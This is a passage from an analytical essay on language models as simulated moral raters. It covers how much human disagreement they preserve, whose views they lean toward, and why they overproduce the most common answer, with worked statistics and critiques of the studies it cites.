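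If 16 of 32 commenters rate the refusal to pay as acceptable, and the model does so in 28 of its 32 answers, the shares are 0.50 and 0.875, and the gap between them is 0.375.

The prompt in the main test told each model only that it was an impartial moral evaluator, so the judgments were in the model's own voice. The test covered ten models from the GPT, Claude, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DBRX families, the newest from January 2025. The GPT models did best, with an average gap of about 0.25. The text gives 0.28 for Claude models, although an appendix lists 0.29 to 0.33 for the three individual models. A panel that drew answers from all ten models at random did better than any single model, with a gap of 0.22. Persona prompting didn't help. Personas with an age and gender, or with scores that the researchers inferred from commenters' Reddit activity, had gaps of 0.27 to 0.29.

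The gap between model and human shares was small when at least nine in ten commenters gave the same verdict. It rose to about 0.30 for the panel and 0.34 for the GPT models when commenters split almost evenly.

These figures need a benchmark, because even a perfect simulator would miss by something. Suppose every commenter and every model answer has an independent 50 per cent chance of being "acceptable". A share based on 32 such answers has a variance of 0.25/32. The difference between two of these shares has twice that variance, 0.0156, and so a standard deviation of 0.125. The average size of a normally distributed difference, ignoring its sign, is about 0.8 times its standard deviation, which gives 0.10. The observed gaps on evenly split dilemmas are therefore about three times what chance would produce. (The same benchmark casts some doubt on the authors' remedy, Dynamic Moral Profiling,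 whose reported gap of 0.05 on these dilemmas is lower than chance should allow.)

The 1,618 dilemmas fall into five bands of almost equal size, according to the share of commenters in the majority. For each band, the table compares the gap expected from a perfect simulator with the gaps expected from two very crude raters, one that always gives the majority's verdict and one that tosses a coin. The figures are calculated from the middle of each band, with 32 answers on each side.

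| Commenters in the majority | Perfect simulator | Always the majority's verdict | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| 60–70% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| 70–80% | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80–90% | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 90–100% | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The GPT models' average of 0.25 is thus no better than a rater would get by ignoring every minority, and hardly better than one would get by tossing a coin. Either fault could produce an average close to this, but the models did worst in the bands where people disagreed most, which we would expect from copying the majority but not from tossing a coin.

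The GPT models didn't always copy the majority. In the most contested band, their gap was 0.34, smaller than the 0.45 that always copying the majority would give, so their answers must have varied somewhat. Since their overall average matched a majority-copier's, they must have done worse than one on the other dilemmas, which means they sometimes took the minority's side.

The results at a temperature of 0 support this reading. A model at that setting gives nearly the same answer every time, but that answer is evidently sometimes the minority's. A rater that never varies can't average below 0.25 on these dilemmas, and GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.41. If minority answers were equally common in all five bands, GPT-4o-mini must have given them on roughly 18 per cent of dilemmas and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 32 per cent. The rates would be higher if the minority answers came mostly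 on close dilemmas.

Some of the gap may come from the way the researchers prepared the dilemmas. Models had probably seen the forum in training and tended to side with the narrator, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post as a neutral summary. It then checked three times whether the summary still looked like a forum post, and only 7.2 per cent of posts passed. Before the rewriting, the models agreed with commenters much less when the commenters overwhelmingly condemned the narrator than when they overwhelmingly backed him. Afterwards, they agreed about equally well in both cases.

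The models read summaries, but the commenters had judged the original posts. In a check with 100 other people, readers of the two versions mostly agreed on details such as who the narrator was and what the dispute was about, but nobody asked them for a verdict. If a summary leaves out the sneering tone that turned commenters against the narrator, a model can reach a different verdict because of the missing tone.

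The human verdicts are limited too, because they come from English-speaking Reddit users who chose to comment and could read earlier replies before posting. The two versions of the study also contradict each other. The 2026 version reports that 63 per cent of verdicts went against the narrator and 27 per cent in favour, while the 2025 preprint, also called *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2025), has these figures the other way round. They add up to only 90 per cent, although the researchers kept just two kinds of verdict. The preprint also says that the models usually settled on "acceptable" in contested dilemmas, but the later version leaves this out. These discrepancies make it unclear whether the models were more lenient than people or just more uniform.

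### The values behind the verdicts

A moral graph is made of values, so the reasons people give matter as well as their verdicts. Russo and colleagues used software to extract the values mentioned in every reason, human and simulated, and sorted 3,783 different expressions into 60 values. The models' ten most frequent values made up 81.6 per cent of all their mentions, compared with 35.2 per cent for people's top ten.

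Nine of the ten values that the models mention most often are also in people's top ten, but the models rely on them far more. Autonomy, for example, accounts for 22.3 per cent of the models' mentions and 5.5 per cent of people's. People mention some values more often than the models do, including inclusivity, convenience and communication.

The contrast between people and models is much weaker within a single dilemma. The researchers measured this with normalised entropy, which is 0 if every reason cites the same value and 1 if all the values come up equally often. People averaged 0.57 and models 0.46. Much of the human variety must therefore come from citing different values in different situations, while models keep citing autonomy and care. The entropy figures are more relevant to a vote on two values in one context, and they show a moderate loss of variety. Even that loss may partly reflect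 the instructions, since the models had to be concise and the commenters did not.

### How much spread survives in surveys

The Singapore survey allows a more direct measurement, because GPT-5.4 played the part of real survey participants, at a temperature of 1. Lam and colleagues report that the simulated answers were less spread out than the human ones on all 27 questions. Their standard deviation was on average 24 per cent of the human figure when the model answered a few questions at a time, and 23 per cent when it answered them all at once. Leaving out the eight questions about the effects of immigration, the item-by-item figures for the 19 moral questions average 22 and 20 per cent.

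| Act | People's standard deviation | GPT-5.4's standard deviation | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 2.99 | 2.08 | 70% |
| Fornication | 2.99 | 1.68 | 56% |
| Divorce | 2.86 | 1.24 | 43% |
| Abortion | 2.70 | 1.09 | 40% |
| Euthanasia | 3.17 | 1.18 | 37% |
| Death penalty | 2.99 | 0.64 | 21% |
| Parents beating children | 2.48 | 0.48 | 19% |
| Benefits fraud | 2.20 | 0.00 | 0% |

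These figures are for a few questions at a time, on the survey's ten-point scale.

Homosexuality is the clear exception. Lam and colleagues suggest that the model recognises it as Singapore's "one live moral cleavage". Their own data don't support this, since people's answers varied just as much on fornication and the death penalty, and more on euthanasia. They also call the 70 per cent a share of variance, but it is a share of the standard deviation, and the share of variance is 48 per cent.

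A likelier explanation is that the model treats each persona's religion and age as strong clues to their view of homosexuality but weak clues to their view of the death penalty. This is a guess, but breaking the answers down by religion would test it. Where the simulation did preserve disagreement, its mean was still well above the real one.

The human figures probably overstate moral disagreement in some cases. If one person in 50 misread the scale and answered 10 on theft, and everyone else answered 1, the standard deviation would be 1.26, which is higher than the real figure of 1.11. A simulated sample that unanimously condemns theft may therefore be missing little more than people's mistakes. A unanimous sample on the death penalty would be missing real disagreement, because the human average is near the middle of the scale and the answers spread across most of it.

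Simulated philosophers kept far more of their disagreement. *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* (Shi and Haupt, 2026) uses the profiles of 277 professional philosophers and their answers to 100 questions from the PhilPapers Survey, a large poll of the profession. Seven models answered as each philosopher, based on the philosopher's university, doctorate, specialisms and interests. The researchers scored answers from 0 ("reject") to 1 ("accept"), so the largest possible variance is 0.25.

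The average variance per question was 0.062 for the philosophers. It was 0.026 for GPT-5.1, 0.027 for GPT-4o and 0.043 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the smaller open models fell within the same range. Shi and Haupt describe the human variance as 1.4 to 2.4 times higher. Measured by standard deviation, the models kept roughly 65 to 83 per cent of the human spread, compared with 24 per cent in Singapore, so "collapse" seems too strong a word for the loss here.

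This doesn't mean that models are better at simulating philosophers than Singaporeans, because the studies differ in their models, questions and personas. Philosophers' specialisms may also predict their views on free will better than Singaporeans' home languages predict their views on bribery. Only 18 of the 100 questions in the philosopher study are classed as ethics or applied ethics, and the variance figures cover all 100. Models were also less accurate on some of the moral questions, including capital punishment, which was among the five questions on which their answers differed most from those of the real philosophers.

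### Missing answers and a temperature of zero

The philosophers' answers are an unreliable standard of comparison because each philosopher chose which questions to answer. Only 5,281 answers exist, about 53 per question, and the other 80.9 per cent of possible answers are missing. The human variance would be higher than for the whole profession if people mostly answered questions on which they hold firm views, but lower if they mostly answered in their own fields and specialists tend to converge. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

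The models also answered for many philosophers who had left the question blank. It would be fairer to compare variances only where both the philosopher and the simulated version answered. The three commercial models gave a readable reply every time, yet 51 to 64 per cent of their answers are missing, without explanation. Perhaps personas that accepted one of several options left the others blank. If so, the calculation missed some of the disagreement between personas.

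Shi and Haupt also set the temperature to 0, so each persona gave only its likeliest answer. To see what this does, it helps to split the variance of the answers, Y, into two parts, where B stands for a person's background, as in the formula for silicon sampling:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | B]) + E[Var(Y | B)]

People with different backgrounds disagree, and so do people who share a background. A temperature of 0 removes the second kind of disagreement, because the model always gives the same answer for two simulated philosophers with the same profile.

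As with the curiosity story, recording only the most likely answers can turn a 60 per cent majority into a unanimous vote. It can also exaggerate the difference between two groups. Suppose half of all philosophers specialise in a field, and that 60 per cent of the specialists and 40 per cent of the others accept some view. If a model estimates these figures exactly but gives only each persona's more likely answer, all the specialists will accept the view and all the others will reject it. The total variance is still the correct 0.25, but all the disagreement is now between the two groups, and the correlation between specialism and opinion rises from 0.2 to 1.

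The study's simulated specialists agreed with each other far more than real ones do. In GPT-5.1's answers, specialising in the philosophy of biology correlated at 0.93 with the biological view of personal identity, roughly the view that a person continues to exist as long as the same living organism does. Among real philosophers, the strongest correlation between a specialty and a view was 0.57 in the sample of 277, and 0.29 in the full survey of 1,785.

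Real philosophers of biology in the sample were 11 percentage points more likely than others to hold the biological view, but the difference was not statistically significant in the sample or in the full survey. In the responses simulated by four of the models, the difference averaged about 43 points. The human comparison in the sample includes fewer than five specialists, so the evidence that this agreement is an artifact of the models comes mainly from the full survey.

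In another of the study's examples, the models exaggerated a real difference. In the full survey, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than other philosophers to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason. In the models' answers, the gap was 69 points. The models also reproduced one large, real divide. Nearly 78 per cent of specialists in the philosophy of religion are theists, about 61 points more than among other philosophers, and GPT-5.1's personas showed a similarly strong link between that specialism and theism.

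A temperature of 0 could have produced much of this exaggeration, but probably not all of it. In *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three models answer questions about musical taste as 9,249 Americans, at a temperature of 1. The simulated answers still exaggerated the differences in taste by gender and race. The study was about music rather than moral judgment, but the exaggeration looks much the same.

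If simulated raters understate the disagreement within a group, the damage to wisdom votes would be greatest where a minority has relevant experience. Suppose a researcher adds palliative nurses to a simulated sample because of their experience with dying patients. Real nurses disagree about what these patients want to hear, often because they have seen different deaths. Simulated nurses might all give the answer that outsiders expect from a nurse, and the researcher could easily mistake their agreement for expertise.

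### Whether the right individuals disagree

All the figures so far treat each question separately. But a simulated sample can have the right split on every question and still contain nobody who answers like a real person. Suppose 100 people vote on two arrows, and 50 answer yes to both and 50 answer no to both. In a simulated sample, 50 raters answer yes and then no, and the other 50 answer no and then yes. Each vote splits 50–50 in both samples, so every per-question measure of dispersion matches.

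Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) devised a test for this problem in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*. They picked 100 questions from each of two American surveys, one on social, religious and political values and the other on voting and parties. The results therefore concern opinion in general more than moral judgment. They divided people into hundreds of overlapping groups, such as women in their thirties, and had six models each simulate 100 members of every group.

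For each real person, the researchers measured the distance between her 100 answers and those of the most similar simulated respondent, then did the same with the most similar other real person. Their "respondent coverage gap" is the 95th percentile of the first set of distances divided by the 95th percentile of the second. A score of 1 means that the simulated sample represents people as well as a second sample of real people would, and a higher score means that some people have no close simulated counterpart.

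| Source of the simulated respondents | Score, values survey | Score, voting survey |
|---|---|---|
| A second sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A statistical model of how pairs of answers go together | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn separately from the group's real answers | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |

All six models did worse than a method that ignores all connections between opinions. But that method had a large advantage because it used the real answers of the people in the test, while the models were given only their demographics. When the researchers adjusted the models' answers to match the correct split on each question, the scores fell to 1.13–1.15 on the values survey and 1.18–1.23 on the voting survey. The models' answers therefore reflect some of the connections between opinions, but less well than a fairly simple statistical model can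 learn them from the data.

The models failed in different ways. Llama-3.3-70B produced only fairly typical respondents, so people with unusual combinations of views had no counterpart. On the voting survey, GPT-5.4-nano, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20b produced varied respondents, but many gave combinations of answers unlike those of any real person. These three models would have scored well on a measure of variety alone.

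For the same reason, adding randomness is a poor fix. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1.5 changed each model's score by at most 0.033 and made the simulated respondents less like real people. Scores improved slowly as samples grew. With 10,000 simulated respondents per group instead of 100, three of the models still scored between 1.09 and 1.13 on a subset of the values survey, while separate random draws reached 1.00. The larger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than separate draws on the voting survey, by at most 0.016.

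This test checks only whether somebody in a particular woman's simulated group gives answers similar to hers, not whether her own simulated version does. The Singapore study did compare people with their own simulated versions, with a match rate of about 40 per cent. It also comes closest to testing how moral opinions combine. Lam and colleagues measured how strongly each pair of moral opinions went together, from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. Across all the pairs they could compare, the simulated associations correlated with the real ones at 0.57 when GPT-5.4 answered a few questions at a time and at 0.69 when it answered them all at once. The association between views of casual sex and of fornication was 0.40 in the survey, but 0.57 and 0.88 in the two simulated samples.

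The tally for a single arrow is the same regardless of who else each voter agrees with. But finding out whether the same people are outvoted on abortion, on discipline and on everything else requires following individuals from one vote to the next. A synthetic moral graph could have the right count on every arrow and still not show that one group had lost every time.

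## Whose views do simulated raters lean toward?

Researchers have given at least three incompatible accounts of whose views simulated raters lean toward. If one group kept losing in a synthetic moral graph, which group it was would depend on this leaning.

### Three hypotheses

The *majority hypothesis* is that a simulated rater gives the most common answer in the population it stands in for. The *group hypothesis* is that it leans toward one group, such as liberals, graduates or Westerners, regardless of whom it is supposed to represent. Each model may also have firm answers of its own, which happen to be close to one group's on one question and another group's on the next. Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025) call this pattern *machine bias* in *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*

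The three hypotheses often predict the same answer. If most people and most graduates think curiosity is wiser than discipline, and the model agrees, its answer fits all three. A researcher can tell the hypotheses apart only by using questions on which the majority and the favoured group disagree. For example, she could simulate the residents of a religious town where few people went to university, using six pairs of values on which most residents disagree with most graduates.

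| Hypothesis | The model's votes on the six pairs | If she changes the town or the model |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | With the town on nearly all six | In a new town, the votes change to match the new majority |
| Group | With the graduates on nearly all six | A new town makes little difference |
| Machine bias | With the town on some, with the graduates on others | A new model sides with the town on a different set of pairs |

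Nobody seems to have run this test with wisdom votes. Most existing studies average a model's closeness to each group over many survey questions, so they can't show whether the closest group stays the same from one question to the next.

### How researchers score opinion alignment

*Opinion alignment* is how closely a model's answers match those of a specified group of people. Two studies from 2023 established the usual approach to measuring it. Both compare the probability a model assigns to each option of a survey question with the share of people who chose that option, but they use different formulas.

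Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, use the Wasserstein distance, W. This is the smallest total movement that would turn one set of answers into the other, where shifting everybody by one option counts as 1. For a question with N options:

alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

The final score is the average over all questions. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the model and the group are always at opposite ends of the scale.

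*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compares two sets of answers using 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, a similarity score that depends on how much they overlap. The score ignores the order of the options, so "probably" is as far from "definitely" as from "definitely not".

Suppose people judge whether the man who moved from discipline to curiosity became wiser, choosing "definitely not", "probably not", "probably" or "definitely". In group A, 40 per cent answer "probably" and 60 per cent "definitely". In group B, half answer "definitely not" and half "probably". One model always answers "probably", while another picks each of the four options equally often.

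Sixty per cent of group A would have to move one step to match the model that always answers "probably", so W is 0.6 and the score is 1 − 0.6/3 = 0.80. Half of group B would have to move two steps, so W is 1 and the score is 0.67. The Jensen–Shannon scores in the table use base-2 logarithms, which keeps them between 0 and 1.

| Model | Wasserstein score, A | Wasserstein score, B | Jensen–Shannon score, A | Jensen–Shannon score, B |
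|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "probably" | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Random choice | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The model that always answers "probably" is closer to group A under one formula and to group B under the other. The random model has no views, but the Wasserstein score places it much closer to group B, only because group B's answers are more spread out. A high score for a group can therefore mean that the model's answers match the group's opinions, or only that the group is divided and the model's answers are vague.

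### American groups

Santurkar and colleagues gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now obsolete, 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center's polls of Americans and compared their answers with those of 60 demographic groups. The models trained only to predict internet text answered most like moderates, people on low incomes, Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's models that were also trained on human feedback answered more like liberal, well-educated and well-paid people.

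The scores are less clear-cut. This table compares davinci, which had no training on human feedback, with text-davinci-003, which had a lot.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

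Text-davinci-003 was closer to liberals than to conservatives, but it was further from liberals than davinci was. On a question with four options, its scores correspond to an average distance of 0.84 steps from liberals and 1.02 steps from very conservative people. Its distances from rich and poor people differ by about a twentieth of a step. These differences are small compared with the model's distance from every group. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the American public as a whole than any of the models was.

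Ada, one of the smallest models in the test, had the highest score with all five ideological groups. Since it was also the weakest model, its scores more likely came from vague answers, which are never very far from those of a divided public, than from a better understanding of Americans.

Text-davinci-003 had the opposite fault, usually putting more than 99 per cent of its probability on a single option. Santurkar and colleagues therefore checked whether it was giving each group's most common answer. On contentious topics, its answers were close to the most common ones among liberals and moderates. For example, it approved of Joe Biden with a probability of over 99 per cent, although many Democrats did not. This pattern combines the majority and group hypotheses, since the model gave the most common answer within one part of the population.

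This lean varied by topic. On religion, text-davinci-003 was closest to conservatives. Santurkar and colleagues also calculated the share of 23 topics on which a model's closest group was the same as its closest group overall, averaged over traits such as ideology, income and religion. Text-davinci-003 scored 0.575. Ideology and income each have five groups, so picking the closest group at random would give about 0.2 for those traits, and more for traits with fewer groups. The model's lean toward certain groups was therefore probably real, but it was often closest to a different group on individual topics.

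Santurkar and colleagues had language models answer 500 contentious questions as members of 22 groups. Most models moved closer to the views of the group they were imitating, but by similar amounts for every group, so they still matched the same groups worse than others. When the models weren't told whom to imitate, none closely matched the views of people over 65, widowed people or frequent churchgoers.

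### Western and non-Western countries

Durmus and colleagues made the same kind of comparison between countries by giving one Anthropic model 2,556 questions from two international surveys. By default, its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When the questions were in Russian, Chinese or Turkish, the model's answers still weren't closest to those of people who speak these languages.

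Asking the model how someone from a particular country would respond brought its answers closer to that country's on average, but individual answers could still be far off. When asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8 per cent by default and 73.9 per cent for someone from Russia. Only about 31 per cent of Russians gave that answer, the same share as among Americans. The most common Russian answer was "morally acceptable", at 42.1 per cent, but the model gave this a probability of 0.5 per cent. Its explanation cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity. The majority hypothesis fails here, because the model did not choose the most common answer in the population it was given.

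Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested language more thoroughly. They asked GPT-4o-mini 13 questions about whether an act is justifiable, in the languages of the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. The model answered each question ten times per language, on the same ten-point scale as in the Singapore survey. For countries with several languages, the researchers weighted the answers by the share of survey respondents who used each one. They never told the model to answer as a citizen of any country, so these are own-voice judgments.

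GPT-4o-mini's answers varied with the language, but they matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. Its answers often differed less between Western and non-Western countries than survey responses did, while differences within each bloc were about the same or slightly larger.

Some of this shrinking follows from the method. All of the Peruvians and 95 per cent of the Spaniards took the survey in Spanish, so the model's answers for the two countries will be almost identical. English makes up 86 per cent of the Kenyan answers and 81 per cent of the Singaporean ones, which moves the model's answers for both countries closer to its answers for Britain. Shared languages can't explain the results for languages that only one country uses, but they make the size of the effect hard to judge.

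The results by type of act are more informative, because each hypothesis fits some of them.

| Acts | GPT-4o-mini's answers compared with the surveys | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits fraud, fare-dodging, tax cheating, bribery | Near the bottom of the scale in almost every language, and stricter than most populations' averages | Majority |
| Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex | Within the range of Western populations, whatever the language | Group |
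| Suicide, prostitution, death penalty | Often more accepting than non-Western populations, with no clear pattern for Western ones | Group, but weakly |
| Political violence | Usually more accepting than people, and very different from one country to another | Machine bias |

The low averages on fraud and bribery suggest that "never" is the most common human answer. If so, the majority hypothesis fits the models' answers on these topics. A model that always answered "never" would match the most common answer in each country but have a lower average than the people there, because a minority of them are more forgiving. Acceptance of political violence is low in every country surveyed, so a model that answers near the middle of the scale is following neither a majority nor a Western group.

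One sentence in the paper describes GPT-4o-mini as more restrictive than non-Western populations on issues such as abortion and divorce. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that its answers cluster in the Western range, since Western populations are more accepting of these acts. The paper's discussion supports the opposite reading, that the model was too permissive for most non-Western countries. GPT-5.4, a much newer model, made similar errors when it answered as Singaporeans.

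### Estimates of other people's morals

A model may also be biased in how it predicts people's answers, whatever it would answer itself. Zewail, Figueroa, Graham and Atari tested this in *Moral stereotyping in large language models*, the study Dolan reports, and found that models overrated Western countries' moral concerns and underrated those of other countries. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a moral questionnaire, repeating every question ten times, and compared the results with the answers of 90,802 people in those countries. They ran similar checks on Llama and Gemini models.

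The questionnaire covers six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. Among Westerners, the models tended to overestimate care and authority. They underestimated equality and purity in most countries, particularly less Westernised ones. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The models' estimates for non-Western countries were still too low when the researchers collected new answers from 4,666 people in nine countries and prompted the models in local languages.

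This error differs from attributing Western opinions to everybody, which would at least produce accurate answers about Westerners. These models portrayed Westerners too favorably. Atari compares the errors to the way liberals and conservatives misjudge each other's values. The people in the main sample answered online, so they may be more educated and more internationally connected than their compatriots. If that makes them more like Westerners, the models' errors about the wider population could be even larger.

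In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) also concludes that models represent Western cultures better, but his table doesn't support this. He gave a questionnaire on the same six concerns to six models, a small and a large one from each of the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They answered 50 times as people from each of 19 countries. Their average error was larger for the five European countries (about 1.57 points) than for the five African ones (about 1.42). Japan had by far the largest error, at 2.97.

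The table also lists each model's error for each country, and each model was most accurate about a different one: Egypt, Nigeria, Japan, Morocco, Belgium and South Africa. Several of the errors exceed 4 points, which is impossible for an average difference on a scale from 1 to 5, so the calculation or the data must be wrong. If the errors were correct, this pattern would be excellent evidence for machine bias. The study by Zewail and colleagues is much stronger evidence for the West's supposed advantage.

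Münker also tested whether the country in the prompt affected the answers. Answers from Qwen's small model differed significantly between countries on 34 of the 36 statements, while those from Mistral's small model differed on only two. A significant difference doesn't mean the answers changed in the right direction, as the Russian example shows.

### Groups as outsiders see them

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) offers an explanation for why a model might respond to a description of a person with a stereotype. People rarely state their identity when they write, so a model has little chance to learn which texts blind people wrote. When the words "blind person" do appear, a sighted person may well have written them. A prompt that contains these words therefore tends to bring up what others write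 about blind people.

The researchers recruited 3,200 people and studied 16 identities, defined by race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered questions as themselves, while others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models, including GPT-4, answered as members of each group in the summer of 2023, so these results are also dated. The researchers used six measures to check whether the models' answers were closer to those of real members or to outsiders' imitations.

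When models were asked what it is like to belong to the group, their answers for a White person were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and measure, compared with 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. The researchers suggest that White people seldom mention their own race, so much of the text that mentions it comes from others. On two other questions, one of them about immigration, the effect was weaker for White people (15 of 48 combinations) but still present for non-binary people (32) and people with impaired vision (27).

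For example, when GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to fully see the crowds at the border or the faces of people seeking entry. A sighted person trying to sound blind would be more likely to bring up eyesight than a blind person, who could hold any opinion on immigration and would probably base it on the same things as everybody else.

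The answer might still have come out at the right point on a scale from "fewer immigrants" to "more immigrants". This matters for a moral graph because its cards consist of what people attend to. If 60 per cent of both the blind participants and the personas vote for a value, the tally looks right. But if the researcher also has the personas write the cards, the graph could fill up with concerns about blindness that no blind person raised.

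Errors can also cancel out in an average. Suppose the members of a community rate the importance of care at 3 out of 5 and purity at 4, while personas rate care at 4 and purity at 3. Both average 3.5, so the personas seem to have the right level of moral concern. But they would probably vote the opposite way from the community when choosing the wiser of two cards, one about compassion and one about keeping the body sacred. Zewail and colleagues found errors of roughly this kind, with care too high in some countries and purity too low in others.

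Wang and colleagues' results may not apply directly to wisdom votes, for two reasons. First, they found no such effect on narrow tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive, because neither people's identities nor the personas made much difference to the answers. A yes-or-no vote may be closer to that task than to an essay on immigration. Second, the effect depends on how a researcher describes the persona. Giving it a typically Black name, such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the label "Black man" often brought the answers closer to those of real Black participants, though they still differed.

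### The case for machine bias

Boelaert and colleagues challenge the idea that these errors show a preference for some group. They agree that current models can't replace survey participants, and they found a strong bias and little variation in the answers on each topic. But the direction of the bias varied randomly from one topic to the next. *Les LLM ont-ils leur propre vision du monde ?* (2024), a set of French reading notes, quotes an earlier version of the paper, according to which a model can be called socially biased only if it *consistently* favours the position of a person or group. Distance from the true answers isn't enough, since it may be noise.

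This is a fair demand, and average scores don't meet it. Some group always comes first in a ranking, even if the model leans toward none of them. If a coin toss decided which of two groups a model was closer to on each of 23 topics, one of the groups would come out ahead on at least 15 topics about one time in five. With 60 groups, an apparent favourite is even more likely to appear by chance. Durmus and colleagues' map of countries has this weakness because it shows average closeness, not how often the same countries come first.

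Models also differ from each other, which makes it hard to generalise about whom "AI" favours. PsyPost reports on research that links models' political leanings to their makers. The same article describes an experiment in which answers focused more on relationships and context when the prompts were in Chinese, and were more individualistic when the prompts were in English.

Random bias can't be the whole explanation, though, because some biases recur on related questions and in models from different years, even if they disappear on other topics. The group closest to text-davinci-003 was more stable than chance would suggest. On sex, divorce and euthanasia, GPT-4o-mini stayed within the Western range across languages, and GPT-5.4's errors about Singapore went in the same direction on divorce and homosexuality.

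According to the passages in the reading notes, Boelaert and colleagues also found that social characteristics in the prompt barely changed the models' answers. Some other models are more sensitive to such details. GPT-5.1's simulated philosophers exaggerated the link between specialism and opinion, and Durmus and colleagues' model completely changed its answer about sex between unmarried people when the prompt mentioned Russia.

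The group hypothesis therefore fits questions of sexual and personal morality best, with Westerners as the group, and it fits some of the older OpenAI models on American politics. The majority hypothesis fits well on questions where nearly everyone agrees, such as fraud, but those questions hardly test it. Machine bias best describes the remaining results, including the answers on political violence and the fact that no group is consistently favoured across topics. Any of the three could apply to a wisdom vote between two religious values, so a researcher can't predict which way a model will lean from its reputation as liberal or Western.

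### A majority of whom?

Whether a simulated rater follows the majority or overrules it depends on whose votes it replaces. Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. It chose the economy with a probability of 1.35 per cent, compared with 41.2 per cent of Americans, 48.7 per cent of Turks and 83.1 per cent of Russians. In favouring democracy, the model probably agrees with most Americans but with at most 17 per cent of Russians.

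The relevant population may be smaller than a country. In *Nationally representative, locally misaligned*, Bollen, Higton Durrant and Sands (2025) had models assess street-view images of neighbourhoods in an American city, and found that the assessments were representative of national views but misaligned with local ones. For a question about which streets look safe, local people's judgment is arguably the one that counts.

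A model's training text is another population with its own majorities, and nobody has surveyed it. It gives more weight to people who write a lot, people whom others quote, and languages with many websites. Suppose that 80 per cent of the passages about ageing parents in a model's training text recommend respecting their independence, while 70 per cent of the families in a particular town think that parents should move in with their children. A model that repeats the most common view in its training text would give the minority view in that town. If the organisers consulted only the town, they would think the model favoured a minority, because they could not see that it was repeating the majority view in its training text.

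## Why do models give the most common answer too often?

If 80 per cent of the training passages about ageing parents recommend respecting their independence, a model that matched those proportions would recommend something else about one time in five. Real models often give the common answer almost every time, so the balance of the text can't be the whole explanation. Other causes may include how a model learns from text, a setting that controls how it picks words, the later training that turns it into an assistant, and the prompt.

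### Pretraining and uneven text

In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict each next word in a very large collection of text. Its penalty for each word is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose that after some kind of passage, the next word is "yes" 60 times in 100 and "no" 40 times. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 has an average penalty of 0.67. The penalty rises to 1.06 if the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.92, and to 1.85 at 0.99. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, so pretraining discourages a model from giving the most common word too much probability.

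A model that has had only pretraining is called a *base model*. *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that base models' probabilities match their training text well, and that later training weakens the match.

But a model that matches its training text may still not match a population. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) argues that training text overrepresents dominant languages and ideologies, and that training amplifies the imbalance by favouring frequent patterns over rare ones. Overrepresentation could explain why a model's most common answer isn't the most common one in a particular town. Only amplification would explain why the model gives that answer more often than the text does, and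 the evidence for amplification is weaker. The article is an opinion piece that draws on other studies, and it mostly describes an association between skewed text and skewed output. To show that one causes the other, researchers would have to pretrain the same large model on differently balanced text, which would be very expensive.

Small models make such experiments practical. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) uses an artificial language in which the true probability of every continuation is known. In one experiment, a model with 28 million parameters started with its probability concentrated on the most likely continuations and then trained on samples of different sizes. After training on the smallest samples, it still gave those continuations too often. A concentrated starting point and too little data can therefore cause the problem even if no human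 rater prefers the common answer. The researchers concede that this starting point arguably doesn't represent pretraining from scratch realistically.

### From probabilities to answers

A model can know that the split is 60/40 and still always answer "yes", depending on how it turns probabilities into words. At temperature *T*, it raises each probability *p* to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

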